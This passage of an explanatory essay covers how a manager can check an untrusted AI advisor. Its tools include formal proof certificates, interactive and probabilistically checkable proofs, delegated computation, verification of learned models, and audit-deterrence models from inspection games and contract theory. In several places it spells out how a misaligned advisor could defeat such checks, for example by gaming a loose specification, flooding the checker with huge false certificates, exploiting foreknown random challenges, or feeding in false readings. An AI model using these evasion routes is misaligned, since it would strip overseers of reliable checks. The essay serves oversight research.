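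Under Breitner's supervision, Claude therefore wrote a new checker and a proof that every set of definitions and theorems it accepts is consistent. This proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and bugs in the compiler or the software that runs the checker could still cause errors. De Moura recommends also using a second version in another programming language, which is very unlikely to share those bugs. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran both versions and several independent programs on an exported copy of the proof. This copy could not execute code, which protected against anything malicious in the original files.

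### Certified, but not what was wanted

A valid certificate may prove something other than what its user wanted to know. In October 2026 OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems. According to Buzzard's Xena post, around 38 of these files don't state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. OpenAI never claimed they did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume so.

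The written argument may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match its written proof. Hales lists the result among those with formal proofs, so the mismatch leaves the written argument uncertified but does not undermine the formal theorem.

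Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so no program can certify every translation. People can still compare one short statement with what they meant by it.

In the factory manager's case, the statement to be proved is her specification. Suppose she accepts any setting with a proof that the machine stays below 90 degrees. She would then accept a setting that keeps the machine cool but shakes its bearings loose. An advisor that errs by accident would seldom propose such a setting, but a misaligned one would search for it, and her worst-case payoff would fall back to −h − c.

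She has to write the specification only once, so she can take care over it. If writing it lowers her payoff by 100 and she uses it for 10,000 settings, that is 0.01 per setting. She should not let the advisor write it. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adapt it to suit the proof.

### Certificates for part of an answer

A program can check whether an order to buy a share follows exact rules, but no certificate can prove that the share will rise in value. In *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) test AI recommendations against such rules before considering their returns. The rules reject orders that exceed the available cash, involve a share outside the permitted list, put too much into one holding or cite a fact the advisor was not given.

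One rule concerns fees. Suppose a broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000, or part of $1,000, in an order. The fee is $2.50 for one $900 order but $5 for two $450 orders, so the program can reject the split without any information about the shares.

The study gave two AI models 24 difficult scenarios, three times each. GPT-5.5 satisfied all the rules in 60 percent of its runs and Opus 4.8 in 53 percent. GPT-5.5 failed only on arithmetic, while Opus 4.8 often gave no amounts. Stating the rules in the instructions hardly helped, but when a program supplied the fee calculations, the rates rose to 100 percent for GPT-5.5 and 99 percent for Opus 4.8.

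The rules catch errors that a comparison with a trusted reference portfolio would miss. In a larger test with artificial advisors, the advisor whose choices agreed most with the reference portfolio still broke a rule in 42 percent of its runs.

Whether the shares are worth buying is still a matter of judgment. Barbieri and colleagues say that their audit certifies the process, not the future return. Their reference portfolio would have grown by 20.7 percent a year between 2021 and 2026, compared with 22.8 percent for the same shares held in equal amounts. A misaligned advisor could obey every rule and still recommend the worst share on the list. But the rules cap each holding at 1.3 times the size it would have in an equally divided portfolio. With 20 holdings the cap is 6.5 percent of the portfolio, which is the most the investor would lose if that share became worthless.

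A partial certificate lowers h without removing it. Suppose the factory manager can gain 10 or lose 40, and a check that lowers her payoff by 0.1 can confirm that a setting lies in a range where the worst loss is 5. If the good settings also lie in this range, checking before following the advisor changes her worst and best payoffs from (−40, 10) to (−5.1, 9.9). The trade-off between following and ignoring the advisor is still a straight line, but a much more favourable one. She should now follow the advisor if her weight on the worst case is below 0.66, compared with 0.2 without the check.

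### The cost of producing certificates

An aligned advisor has to produce the certificates, and the manager may end up paying for this work. Suppose it costs her d for each valid certificate. Her worst case is still −c, but her best case falls to g − c − d. If checking a setting without a certificate costs c₀, she should ask for certificates when

c + (1 − η)d < c₀.

The cost d is multiplied by the weight on the best case, because she pays it only if the advisor delivers. With c = 0.01, c₀ = 1 and equal weights, she should be willing to pay up to 1.98 for a certificate, twice the 0.99 it saves her in checking.

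Some certificates take almost no extra work to produce. In the two-shift example, the program already assigns workers one after another, so it only has to record which earlier worker determined each assignment. When two workers who quarrel end up on the same shift, tracing these records back gives the odd chain.

Other certificates require a lot of computation. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the announcement of a Lean library that confirms the Riemann hypothesis only up to a height of 100 million. The library has 240 million lines and took more than 240,000 processor hours to build, or about 27 years on a single processor. The general proof that appeared a week later covers every height in far fewer lines, so the resources a certificate requires can depend heavily on finding the right argument.

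The advisor also influences how much computing power a check takes. Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. A misaligned advisor could send an enormous false certificate to waste the manager's resources. The manager can prevent this by limiting the length of a check, but then she may reject some valid certificates. One program that Sutherland used on the Riemann proof stopped at its default limit on five of the 175,187 files, and accepted them once he raised the limit. If a proof is written in a suitable form, a checker can save effort by reading only a few randomly chosen places.

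A more serious drawback arises when the advisor has good answers it can't certify. Suppose an aligned advisor can certify 60 percent of its recommendations. With g = h = 10, the manager's payoffs per recommendation depend on what she does with the other 40 percent.

| Recommendations without a certificate | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 6.0 | −0.01 |
| Check them unaided, at a cost of 1 each | 9.6 | −1 |
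| Follow them unchecked | 10.0 | −10 |

If she follows uncertified advice, a misaligned advisor can stop supplying certificates, and she is no safer than if she had never asked for them.

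## Proofs that can be judged from a few random places

A computer that checks a Lean proof has to read every line, because one false step can invalidate the whole argument. If the manager read only ten random steps of a million-step argument with one false step, she would find it about once in 100,000 attempts. Spot-checks failed to protect the valve for the same reason.

She can instead ask the advisor to write its work in a form in which one false step causes errors almost everywhere. The usual method relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points, just as two different lines cross at most once. Suppose the advisor finds the polynomial of degree below one million that passes through the million numbers in its argument, and writes out the polynomial's values at 100 million points. Changing one of the original numbers would change at least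 99 percent of these values.

The manager has no correct version to compare with, so she needs a test that a flawed argument fails almost everywhere. She can also question the advisor, using random numbers it cannot predict. Computer scientists call such an exchange an *interactive proof*, in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier*. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim. The *soundness error* is the highest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted.

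### The sum-check protocol

The *sum-check protocol*, which dates from the early 1990s, lets the manager confirm the sum of a huge number of terms without adding them up. Suppose a machine has three switches, each set to 0 or 1, and its wear follows the formula

f(x, y, z) = 3x + xy + 2yz.

The wear adds up to 18 over the eight possible positions, but a dishonest advisor claims 20. The manager could add eight terms herself, but with 30 switches there would be more than a billion. To keep the numbers small, both sides replace every result with its remainder after division by a prime, here 101.

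The manager first asks for the sum over y and z only, leaving x as a variable X. The four terms are 3X, 3X, 4X and 4X + 2, so the true answer is the line 14X + 2. She adds the line's values at X = 0 and X = 1, which should give the claimed total. The true line gives 2 + 16 = 18, so an advisor that has claimed 20 can't send it and has to make up another line, such as 16X + 2, which gives 2 + 18 = 20.

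She then draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and puts it in place of x. The true line gives 72 and the false one gives 82. The advisor now has to defend a new false claim, that f(5, y, z) adds up to 82 over the four positions of the other two switches. The two lines cross only at x = 0, so only one of the 101 possible draws would have made the new claim true.

The next two rounds do the same for y and z.

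| Round | True line | False line | Random number | Value on true line | Value on false line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14X + 2 | 16X + 2 | 5 | 72 | 82 |
| 2 | 12X + 30 | 22X + 30 | 3 | 66 | 96 |
| 3 | 6X + 30 | 36X + 30 | 2 | 42 | 102, which leaves 1 |

After the third round, there is nothing left to sum. The advisor's answers imply that f(5, 3, 2) is 1, but the manager calculates from the formula that it is 15 + 15 + 12 = 42, so she rejects the claim.

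In each round, the advisor has at most one chance in 101 that the draw turns its false claim into a true one. Over three rounds, its chance of escaping is therefore at most 3/101, or about 3 percent. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general bound. If the formula has degree dᵢ in its i-th variable and there are p possible random numbers, the soundness error is at most

(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/p.

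For 30 switches, a formula of degree 2 in each and a prime of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, this is less than one in 10¹⁶. The manager reads 30 short messages and evaluates the formula once, while the advisor adds more than a billion terms. The manager saves work only because the formula is short. If the terms were a billion separate meter readings, she would need about as long to calculate the final value as to add them all.

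### What the PCP theorem guarantees

Polynomials also allow the manager to check a written argument without questioning the advisor. Suppose the argument is a list of a million numbers, each of which should be twice the one before. Let P be the polynomial that passes through them, so that P(1) is the first number, P(2) the second and so on. Let Z(x) be the product (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 999,999), which is zero at each of the points where a doubling starts. If every doubling is right, there is a polynomial Q for which

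P(x + 1) − 2P(x) = Z(x)Q(x).

The advisor writes out the values of P and Q at a billion points. The manager picks one point at random, reads the three values she needs and checks the equation. Suppose just one doubling is wrong, the one from the 500th number to the 501st. Then at x = 500 the right side is zero and the left side is not, so the two sides are different polynomials. Their degrees are below two million, so they agree at fewer than two million of the billion points, and one random check finds the error at least 99.8 percent of the time. She must also test, again at random places, that the advisor's tables contain the values of polynomials of limited degree.

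The *PCP theorem*, named after "probabilistically checkable proofs", extends this idea to all formal proofs. Anyone who has a formal proof can rewrite it so that a reader can judge with 99 percent accuracy whether it is valid by looking at a fixed number of randomly chosen letters. That number is the same whether the proof has a thousand lines or a billion. Five independent tests reduce the chance of accepting a false proof to one in ten billion.

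The theorem limits how much of the proof the manager reads, but she still has to read the statement and work out where to look. It also does little to limit the advisor's work. The length of the rewritten proof can be any fixed power of the original's, and squaring a million lines gives a trillion. For this reason, practical systems combine written messages with questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these systems let the prover send long messages over several rounds, and the verifier reads only a few places in them.

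### Delegated computation

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum 2017, first presented in 2008) uses the sum-check protocol to let a client hand a computation to a server and confirm the result. It treats the computation as layers of additions and multiplications, each using results from the layer before. A value in one layer can be written as a sum over the previous layer, so the protocol replaces a claim about the output with a claim about the layer before it. Repeating this leads back to the input. A server that lies about the output has to keep making false claims about each earlier layer, and the client can check the last claim against the input, which it already has.

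For a computation with S operations in d layers and n inputs, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum prove that the client's time is proportional to n times a polynomial in d and log S. The layers must follow a regular pattern that a short program can describe. The client saves the most time when many operations can run side by side rather than one after another. The basic protocol can accept a false result half the time, but repeating it 20 times reduces this to about one in a million.

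Engineering calculations usually involve rounding, which a dishonest server can exploit. A nonzero polynomial is rarely exactly zero at a random point, but it can easily be close to zero. If the client tolerates small differences, the server could shrink its error a little in each round until the error fell within the tolerance. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by setting the tolerance for each layer in advance, working backwards from the input. The protocol accepts any result within one distance of the exact answer and almost always rejects results beyond a larger distance.

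Producing a proof still takes far more computing than producing the answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys proofs that a particular AI model produced a given output. Anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes, and proving one step of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. One reason is that the proof has to account for every intermediate value. Proving seems to be getting faster. The 15-minute system handles about 2.6 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while a company reports 53 per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, though on different hardware.

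*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) avoids much of this work by not translating the whole computation into algebra. It starts from the intuition that two models whose outputs differ substantially must also differ in many places internally. This is a weaker basis than an exact count of the points where two polynomials can agree.

Such a proof also shows only that the model carried out its computation, so a misaligned model could supply a valid proof that it had correctly computed bad advice. As with certificates, the manager has to state formally what she wants proved. For example, the advisor can prove that a setting gives the highest output in her simulation program, but not that the simulation matches the real machine.

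### Claims about learned models

Suppose the advisor offers the manager a rule for predicting which machines will overheat. She can use a random sample of past cases to estimate how often the rule is wrong. It is harder to tell whether a much better rule exists, since this seems to require comparing all possible rules, as she would to find the best one herself.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, ask whether an untrusted prover can help a verifier check a model using less data than it would take to find a good one. In what they call *PAC verification* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the verifier must accept a model if its error is close to the lowest possible in a given class of models, and reject it if its error is much higher.

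A small example shows how a prover can help. Suppose every rule predicts overheating above some cut-off speed, and the advisor recommends a cut-off of 50. This cut-off is wrong about 10 percent of machines, 5 percent that overheated at lower speeds and 5 percent that stayed cool at higher speeds. Any higher cut-off would still be wrong about the first group, and any lower one about the second, so every cut-off is wrong about at least 5 percent. The recommended cut-off therefore has at most twice the lowest possible error, which the manager can confirm by estimating the two percentages.

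Verification can take far fewer examples than learning when the rules are more complex. Learning a rule from a class with complexity d, measured by VC dimension, generally takes a number of examples proportional to d. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja (2022) proves that verification takes at least on the order of √d examples, and gives a protocol that achieves this for rules made up of several intervals. If d is 10,000, verification takes 100 examples and learning takes 10,000, ignoring constants and the accuracy required.

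For another class of rules, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues let the prover choose which cases to investigate, while the verifier has only random ones. The verifier can catch false reports because it already knows the answers to some of the cases it asks about. But they found another class for which verification takes about as many examples as learning, so a prover doesn't always help.

A manager who only wants to confirm a model's average score can leave most of the work to the model's owner. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows that confirming an error rate to within δ takes about 1/δ² evaluations by the owner but only about 1/δ by the auditor. For δ = 0.01, that is 10,000 evaluations for the owner and 100 for the auditor, again ignoring constants. In the simplest version, the auditor picks the cases, the owner reports a result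 for each, and the auditor checks the average and re-evaluates a random few. To shift the average by one percentage point, the owner has to falsify at least 1 percent of the results, and 300 random checks would find at least one false result 95 percent of the time.

If the cases come from the real world, the auditor must still collect all 10,000 or so, even though she evaluates few of them. Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange with the owner can reduce this number in general. If both sides accept artificial cases from a public generator, the auditor needs only about 1/δ cases in total, but the result may not hold for real ones.

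### Models that prove their own answers

A good average score doesn't tell the manager whether the answer in front of her is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verification program that it is correct. The program is guaranteed to reject a false answer almost every time, for any question and any model. The rate at which the model succeeds in proving its true answers is only an average, measured on typical questions.

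They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6. The proof is a pair of multipliers, here −1 and 3, which give −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The program checks the sum and confirms that 6 divides both numbers.

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
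|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model had 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The proof is an ordinary certificate, so the experiment tested whether a model can learn to produce proofs, not whether it can answer random questions. If the manager gains 10 from each answer she accepts and ignores the rest, better training raises her best case from about 6 to 9.6, not counting the cost of checking. Training doesn't affect her worst case. The method's main limitation is that each kind of question needs its own verification program and, so far, its own model.

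Greatest common divisors have an exact definition, but many computations rely on answers from a source that nobody can describe mathematically, such as a human expert or a large database. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends single-prover proofs to such computations if the result is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same when a small share ε of the source's answers are wrong. The prover must show that the result follows from the answers it reports. A false result would then require more than a share ε of those answers to be false, so the verifier can find a false one by checking a random sample against the source.

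Guan and colleagues developed a faster version and tested it on images of handwritten digits. Each computation ran a simple classifier on many partial views of an image and took a majority vote. The computations used between 256 and 67 million classifier calls, but the verifier needed only about 76, with at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. For the largest computations, verifying took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long. Below about seven million calls, running the computation would have been quicker than verifying it.

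### Questions that the advisor cannot foresee

The manager can tell the advisor exactly how the protocol works. The guarantee in Amit and colleagues' definition holds even if the prover knows the verification program and has unlimited computing power. But the prover must not know the program's random choices before it has committed to an answer.

If the advisor in the switch example had known that the first random number would be 5, it could have sent the line 25X + 48. At 0 and 1 this gives 48 and 73, which add up to 121, or 20 after subtracting 101. At 5 it gives 173, or 72 after subtracting 101, which is the true value. The advisor could then have told the truth for the rest of the exchange, and the manager would have accepted a total of 20.

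In the same way, an advisor that knew which places in a written proof the manager would read could make only those places consistent. The advisor therefore has to fix the whole text before it learns which places will be read. It can do this without sending the text if it sends a *commitment*, which Xia and colleagues describe as a short fingerprint of a large piece of data. The advisor can later reveal chosen parts and prove that they match the fingerprint. Guan and colleagues avoid fingerprints by restoring the AI model to a saved state before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. This fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

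Many practical systems have no live verifier and instead calculate the random numbers by applying a scrambling function to the prover's own messages. A dishonest prover can then try false proofs in private until one happens to pass. With the 3 percent error of the switch example, this would take about 34 attempts on average, so such systems need a far smaller error. They also depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions.

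The verifier must also follow the protocol exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm for this reason. The manager would therefore do best to leave the questions to a program.

### When one error carries the whole stake

The manager's payoffs are the same as with certificates, except that a false proof can pass with probability s, the soundness error. This lowers her worst-case payoff from −c to −c − sh. She can make s as small as she likes by using a larger prime or repeating the protocol.

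This solves the hidden valve problem, if she can state formally what makes a list of settings safe and useful. Because a flood would lose her 10,000, she previously had to check all 1,000 settings, for payoffs of (−1,000, 9,000). Suppose instead that the advisor can prove that the whole list meets her requirements. If producing the proof lowers her payoff by 500 and checking it lowers her payoff by 1, her payoffs are about (−1, 9,499). She doesn't need to know where the valve is, because checking the proof is equally likely to expose a false claim about any setting.

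If producing the proof took a thousand times as much computing as the advisor's calculation, the proof would cost 500 for a calculation that cost 0.5. For a calculation that cost 10, the proof would cost 10,000, which is the whole gain.

However, the proof covers only the calculation, not the facts that go into it. If the right value for the valve depends on a pressure reading that only the advisor has seen, a false reading can cause a flood even when every step of the calculation is valid. Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that rules out efficient proofs for all computations that consult an outside source. If the result depends on every answer from that source being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

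The manager can sometimes avoid this by making the result depend less on any one fact. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. She could install 101 pressure gauges and set the valve by the median reading. The advisor would have to falsify at least 51 readings to push the median outside the range of the true ones, and ten random checks would miss all the false readings about once in 1,900 attempts. Her expected loss from a flood would then be about 5, compared with 10,000 if she relied on a single reading she couldn't check.

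## When the threat of an audit deters

So far, checks have protected the manager by letting her correct errors, reject a batch or dismiss the advisor. Checks may also lead an advisor that has something to lose to avoid making errors, an effect economists call *deterrence*. An *audit* combines spot-checks with a consequence for the advisor when a check finds an error.

Suppose a maker of spare parts secretly pays the advisor to recommend settings that wear out the machines. The advisor gains G from each bad setting that the manager doesn't check. If she does check it, the advisor gets no payment and loses L, for example through a fine. If she checks each setting with probability q, the advisor's average gain from an error is

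(1 − q)G − qL.

This is zero or less if

q ≥ G/(G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 90, the manager has to check 10 percent of the settings.

| Advisor's loss when caught (L) | Share of settings she must check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 10% |
| 990 | 1% |

If L is 0, the advisor risks nothing by trying to mislead her, so she has to check every setting. A human broker can lose a licence or a reputation, but it is less obvious what an AI system could lose.

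In the original example, a good setting earns the manager 10, a bad one loses her 40, and a check costs 1. If she checks just over 10 percent of the settings, an advisor with G = 10 and L = 90 does best by giving good advice, and she gets about 9.9 per recommendation. Her worst-case payoff is still about −36, because an advisor that wants to do harm whatever happens to it would make every setting bad, and about nine in ten would go unchecked. Deterrence therefore protects her only from advisors that care enough about L.

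### The temptation to stop checking

If the advisor never errs, each check lowers the manager's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so she would like to stop checking. But if the advisor expects her to stop, it will start to err. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler first studied such games in the 1960s to model checks for violations of arms control treaties, as Ferguson and Melolidakis recount in *On the Inspection Game*. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental protection.

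Suppose the manager and the advisor each decide without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the manager's payoff first and the advisor's second.

| | Good setting | Bad setting |
|---|---|---|
| Manager checks | 9, 0 | −1, −90 |
| Manager doesn't check | 10, 0 | −40, 10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the manager and the advisor both have to choose at random. If the advisor errs with probability e, a check lowers the manager's payoff by c and prevents an average loss of eh. She is willing to check some settings and not others only if these amounts are equal, which requires e = c/h, or 2.5 percent. The advisor is willing to err some of the time only if she checks 10 percent of the settings. At these rates neither can gain by changing, and the manager gets 8.75 per recommendation.

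A higher penalty doesn't help the manager. If L rises from 90 to 990, she checks 1 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, but the advisor still errs 2.5 percent of the time, because that rate depends only on her payoffs. Greater losses from undetected errors exactly offset what she saves on checks, so she still gets 8.75. Lowering the cost of a check does help her, since reducing c to 0.1 cuts the error rate to 0.25 percent.

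The result changes if she can *commit* to a checking rate, meaning that she fixes it in advance and the advisor believes she will keep to it. If she commits to checking 11 percent of the settings, the advisor loses 1 on average from each error, so it makes none and she gets 9.89. A higher penalty now raises her payoff, because with L = 990 she can commit to a rate just over 1 percent and get almost 9.99.

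*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a general formula for the threshold rate, which reduces to G/(G + L) in the manager's case. At that rate, the advisor is indifferent between good and bad settings. The manager can always audit slightly more often to make good settings strictly better for the advisor, so she loses almost nothing by ruling out the bad response.

Von Stengel suggests making the commitment believable by letting a "roulette wheel" or similar device decide when to inspect, with odds that the other side can verify. The Texas officials used such a device when they rolled dice in public to select ballots. The advisor can't make a similar commitment, because it would have to announce how often it will cheat when it is supposed to give good advice.

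### A limited number of inspections

In von Stengel's main model, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a larger number of periods. The other side sees each inspection and can count how many remain. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation.

Suppose the manager has one check for ten settings, with G = 10 and L = 90 as before. By von Stengel's formulas, she should use the check on each of the first nine settings with probability 1/19 and save it for the last with probability 10/19. If she commits to this schedule, the advisor behaves well until she uses the check, then makes every remaining setting bad. On average, 45/19, or about 2.4, of the settings are bad.

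She can do much better by making a separate random draw for each setting, with a probability of just over 10 percent that she checks it. She still makes about one check per ten settings on average, but the advisor never reaches a setting that is certain to go unchecked. The disadvantage is that she must be able to make several checks if the draws require them. Von Stengel mentions that treaties could similarly specify an overall frequency of inspections and a public random device.

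Committing to a schedule helps the inspector even when the number of inspections is fixed. If a violation she catches is half as bad for her as one she misses, committing to the schedule above halves her expected loss. The best schedule also doesn't depend on how many violations she has already missed, so she can follow it without knowing that number. This requires the penalty to be proportional to what the violator would have gained from each violation.

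If the manager can't commit in advance to how she will divide her checks, having more of them can make her worse off. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) shows this for an inspector with several sites. Suppose the advisor gains 10 and the manager loses 10 from an undetected error on machine A, while the advisor gains 5 and the manager loses 40 from one on machine B. The advisor can make one error per round, and loses 10 if she catches it. With an average of 0.2 checks per round, she loses 8 per round, all on machine A. With 0.3 checks, machine A becomes less attractive to the advisor, which errs on machine B a fifth of the time, and her loss rises to 13.6. If she could commit, she would assign about 0.27 checks to machine A and 0.03 to machine B, keeping A slightly more attractive to the advisor, and would lose only about 7.3.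 With more than about 0.83 checks per round, she can deter errors on both machines even without commitment, because in this model she saves nothing by skipping checks.

### Audits in contracts

Economists use the term *costly state verification* for contracts in which one side knows the facts and the other must pay to check them. In *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022), Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues trace this work to a model Robert Townsend published in 1979.

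Suppose an investor funds a trader whose business earns either 20 or 100 in a year, with equal probability. Only the trader knows which, and an audit costs the investor 5. The trader agrees to pay 60 after a good year and all 20 after a bad one. If the investor audits every report of a bad year, any trader who lies loses everything, so the trader tells the truth. This resembles an ordinary loan, where the borrower owes a fixed repayment and the lender investigates only when the borrower reports being unable to pay. Townsend derived contracts of this form by assuming that each report either always or never leads to an audit.

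The investor can spend less by auditing at random. After a good year, an honest trader keeps 40. One who falsely reports a bad year keeps 80 if there is no audit and nothing if there is one. Lying could therefore gain or lose the trader 40, so auditing just over half of the reports of a bad year is enough to deter it. This reduces the average cost of audits from 2.50 a year to about 1.25. In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that the best audits are random for a broad class of contracts. Auditing by a fixed rule wastes money because a trader who has something to lose can be deterred by less than certain detection.

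The investor must also commit to the audit in advance. An honest trader reports a bad year only when it is true, so once the report arrives, the investor already knows what an audit would find and would rather save the money.

Sometimes no fine is possible. In Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman's model, several agents may compete for an object, and the only penalty for an agent caught lying is not receiving it. Bayrak and colleagues give the example of a university rector who has funding for one new post and must choose which department gets it. Each department knows how valuable the post would be there, and the rector can check a department's claim at a cost.

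The best policy is to choose a favoured department and a threshold. Suppose a check costs 5, department A is the favourite and the threshold is 60. The rector subtracts 5 from every claim. If the other departments' adjusted claims are all below 60, A gets the post without a check. Otherwise the post goes to the department with the highest adjusted claim, if a check confirms it. For example, if B claims 62 and C claims 55, A gets the post. If B claims 80 and A claims 70, B gets it after a check.

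A department that would otherwise go without the post loses nothing by exaggerating, as in the case where L is 0. The rector therefore checks every claim that wins the post on its merits. The rector skips the check only when A gets the post by default. A's claim doesn't affect the result in that case, so A can't gain by lying.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman assume that the rector knows how likely each value is. Bayrak and colleagues instead look for the best worst-case payoff when the rector knows only a range for each department. If the post is worth between 40 and 90 in department A and between 30 and 100 in B, the rector should favour A and set the threshold at 40. This guarantees a payoff of at least 40, the same as always giving the post to A, but also lets the rector benefit when B has a much better use for it.

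### Preparing for the worst response

A manager who announces a rate of checking also has to predict the response of the other side, who may have several equally good options. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume that they choose the one that is worst for her. In their model, an agency pays benefits according to what applicants report, and commits to an audit rate for each kind of claim. The applicants then settle on an *equilibrium*, a set of reports in which no applicant could gain by changing only their own. If there are several, they settle on the one that is worst for the agency.

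Suppose the agency pays 100, 200 or 300 depending on need, and an applicant it catches in a false claim owes it twice the amount claimed. It audits 20 percent of claims for 200 and 30 percent of claims for 300. A false claim for 200 is then worth 200 − 0.2 × 400 = 120 on average, and a false claim for 300 is worth 300 − 0.3 × 600 = 120. Applicants entitled to 100 will therefore lie, and those entitled to 200 or 300 will tell the truth. Das, Yu and Zhang prove that the average value of the most profitable false claim is always a threshold below which applicants lie and above which they tell the truth.

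To make everyone honest, the agency has to reduce the value of every false claim to just below 100. This requires auditing slightly more than a quarter of the claims for 200 and a third of the claims for 300. The agency never needs to audit claims for 100, because nobody gains by claiming the minimum.

The agency may have no optimal audit rate. In Das, Yu and Zhang's example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and an audit costs 1. Everyone claims 2 if the agency audits less than a quarter of those claims, and everyone is honest if it audits more than a quarter. At exactly a quarter, applicants entitled to 1 are indifferent, so in the worst case they all lie and the agency's payoff is 0.25 per applicant. Just above a quarter, its payoff jumps to nearly 1.875. The payoff gets closer to 1.875 as the rate falls toward a quarter, but never reaches it.

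In practice, this matters less than the size of the jump. At a rate of 26 percent, the agency gets 1.87, so adding a margin reduces its payoff very little, while falling slightly short loses most of it. Das, Yu and Zhang also prove that, under a condition on the penalties, the agency does essentially as well preparing for the worst equilibrium as it would if it could count on the best one.

The condition is that when payments rise, penalties rise by no larger a percentage. A penalty equal to a fixed fee plus a multiple of the amount claimed meets this condition. In Virginia, for example, drivers who evade a toll owe the toll plus a fee of up to $100. Under this condition, the agency gains nothing by waiting to see how many claims of each kind arrive before it sets its audit rates. If the agency pays for each audit separately, a fixed set of rates does as well as any policy that adapts to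 the reports.

If the budget for audits is fixed, the threat of an audit can fail to deter anyone. Suppose 600 people apply for the benefits above and the agency can audit only 100 of them. If all 600 claim 300, each faces a one-in-six chance of an audit, and a false claim is worth 300 − 600/6 = 200 on average. Nobody can do better by claiming less, so everyone may go on claiming the maximum. Each extra false claim lowers the chance that the others will be audited, because the number of audits stays the same.

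Higher penalties and cheaper audits never hurt the agency in this model, because it can audit proportionally less often and still deter the same people at a lower cost. But the model assumes that audits are always accurate. If people were also penalized for honest errors, very high penalties could drive away honest applicants.

### Village roads in Indonesia

People respond to audits too, though less completely than these models predict. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically around $8,800. A village normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken chose 283 villages at random and told them, before building began, that auditors would definitely come. Olken assigned the audits by whole subdistrict because the news might also worry officials in neighbouring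 villages.

To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material they contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had actually cost, with test roads built to allow for ordinary losses of material, and compared the estimate with what the village said it had spent. On average, about 24 percent of the reported spending was missing.

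The promise of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that this reduction more than justified the cost of the audits. But in villages where an audit was certain, almost 20 percent of the money was still missing.

One likely reason is that detection and punishment were both weak. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as bad paperwork, which seldom proved that anyone had stolen. Prosecutions were rare, so officials mainly risked embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. In the manager's terms, an audit rate of 100 percent guaranteed a visit but not detection, and L was small.

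In the audited villages, officials gave more of the project's jobs to their own relatives, which an auditor comparing receipts with materials would not notice. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that one kind of corruption can replace another. The eight-point fall may therefore overstate how much the audits reduced corruption overall.

Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects themselves. Invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money raised attendance by about 40 percent, but had little effect on total missing spending. The invitations reduced missing wages, perhaps because workers had a personal reason to make sure they got paid. But most of the spending was on materials, and the invitations had no effect on how much of that went missing.

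### Income tax in Denmark

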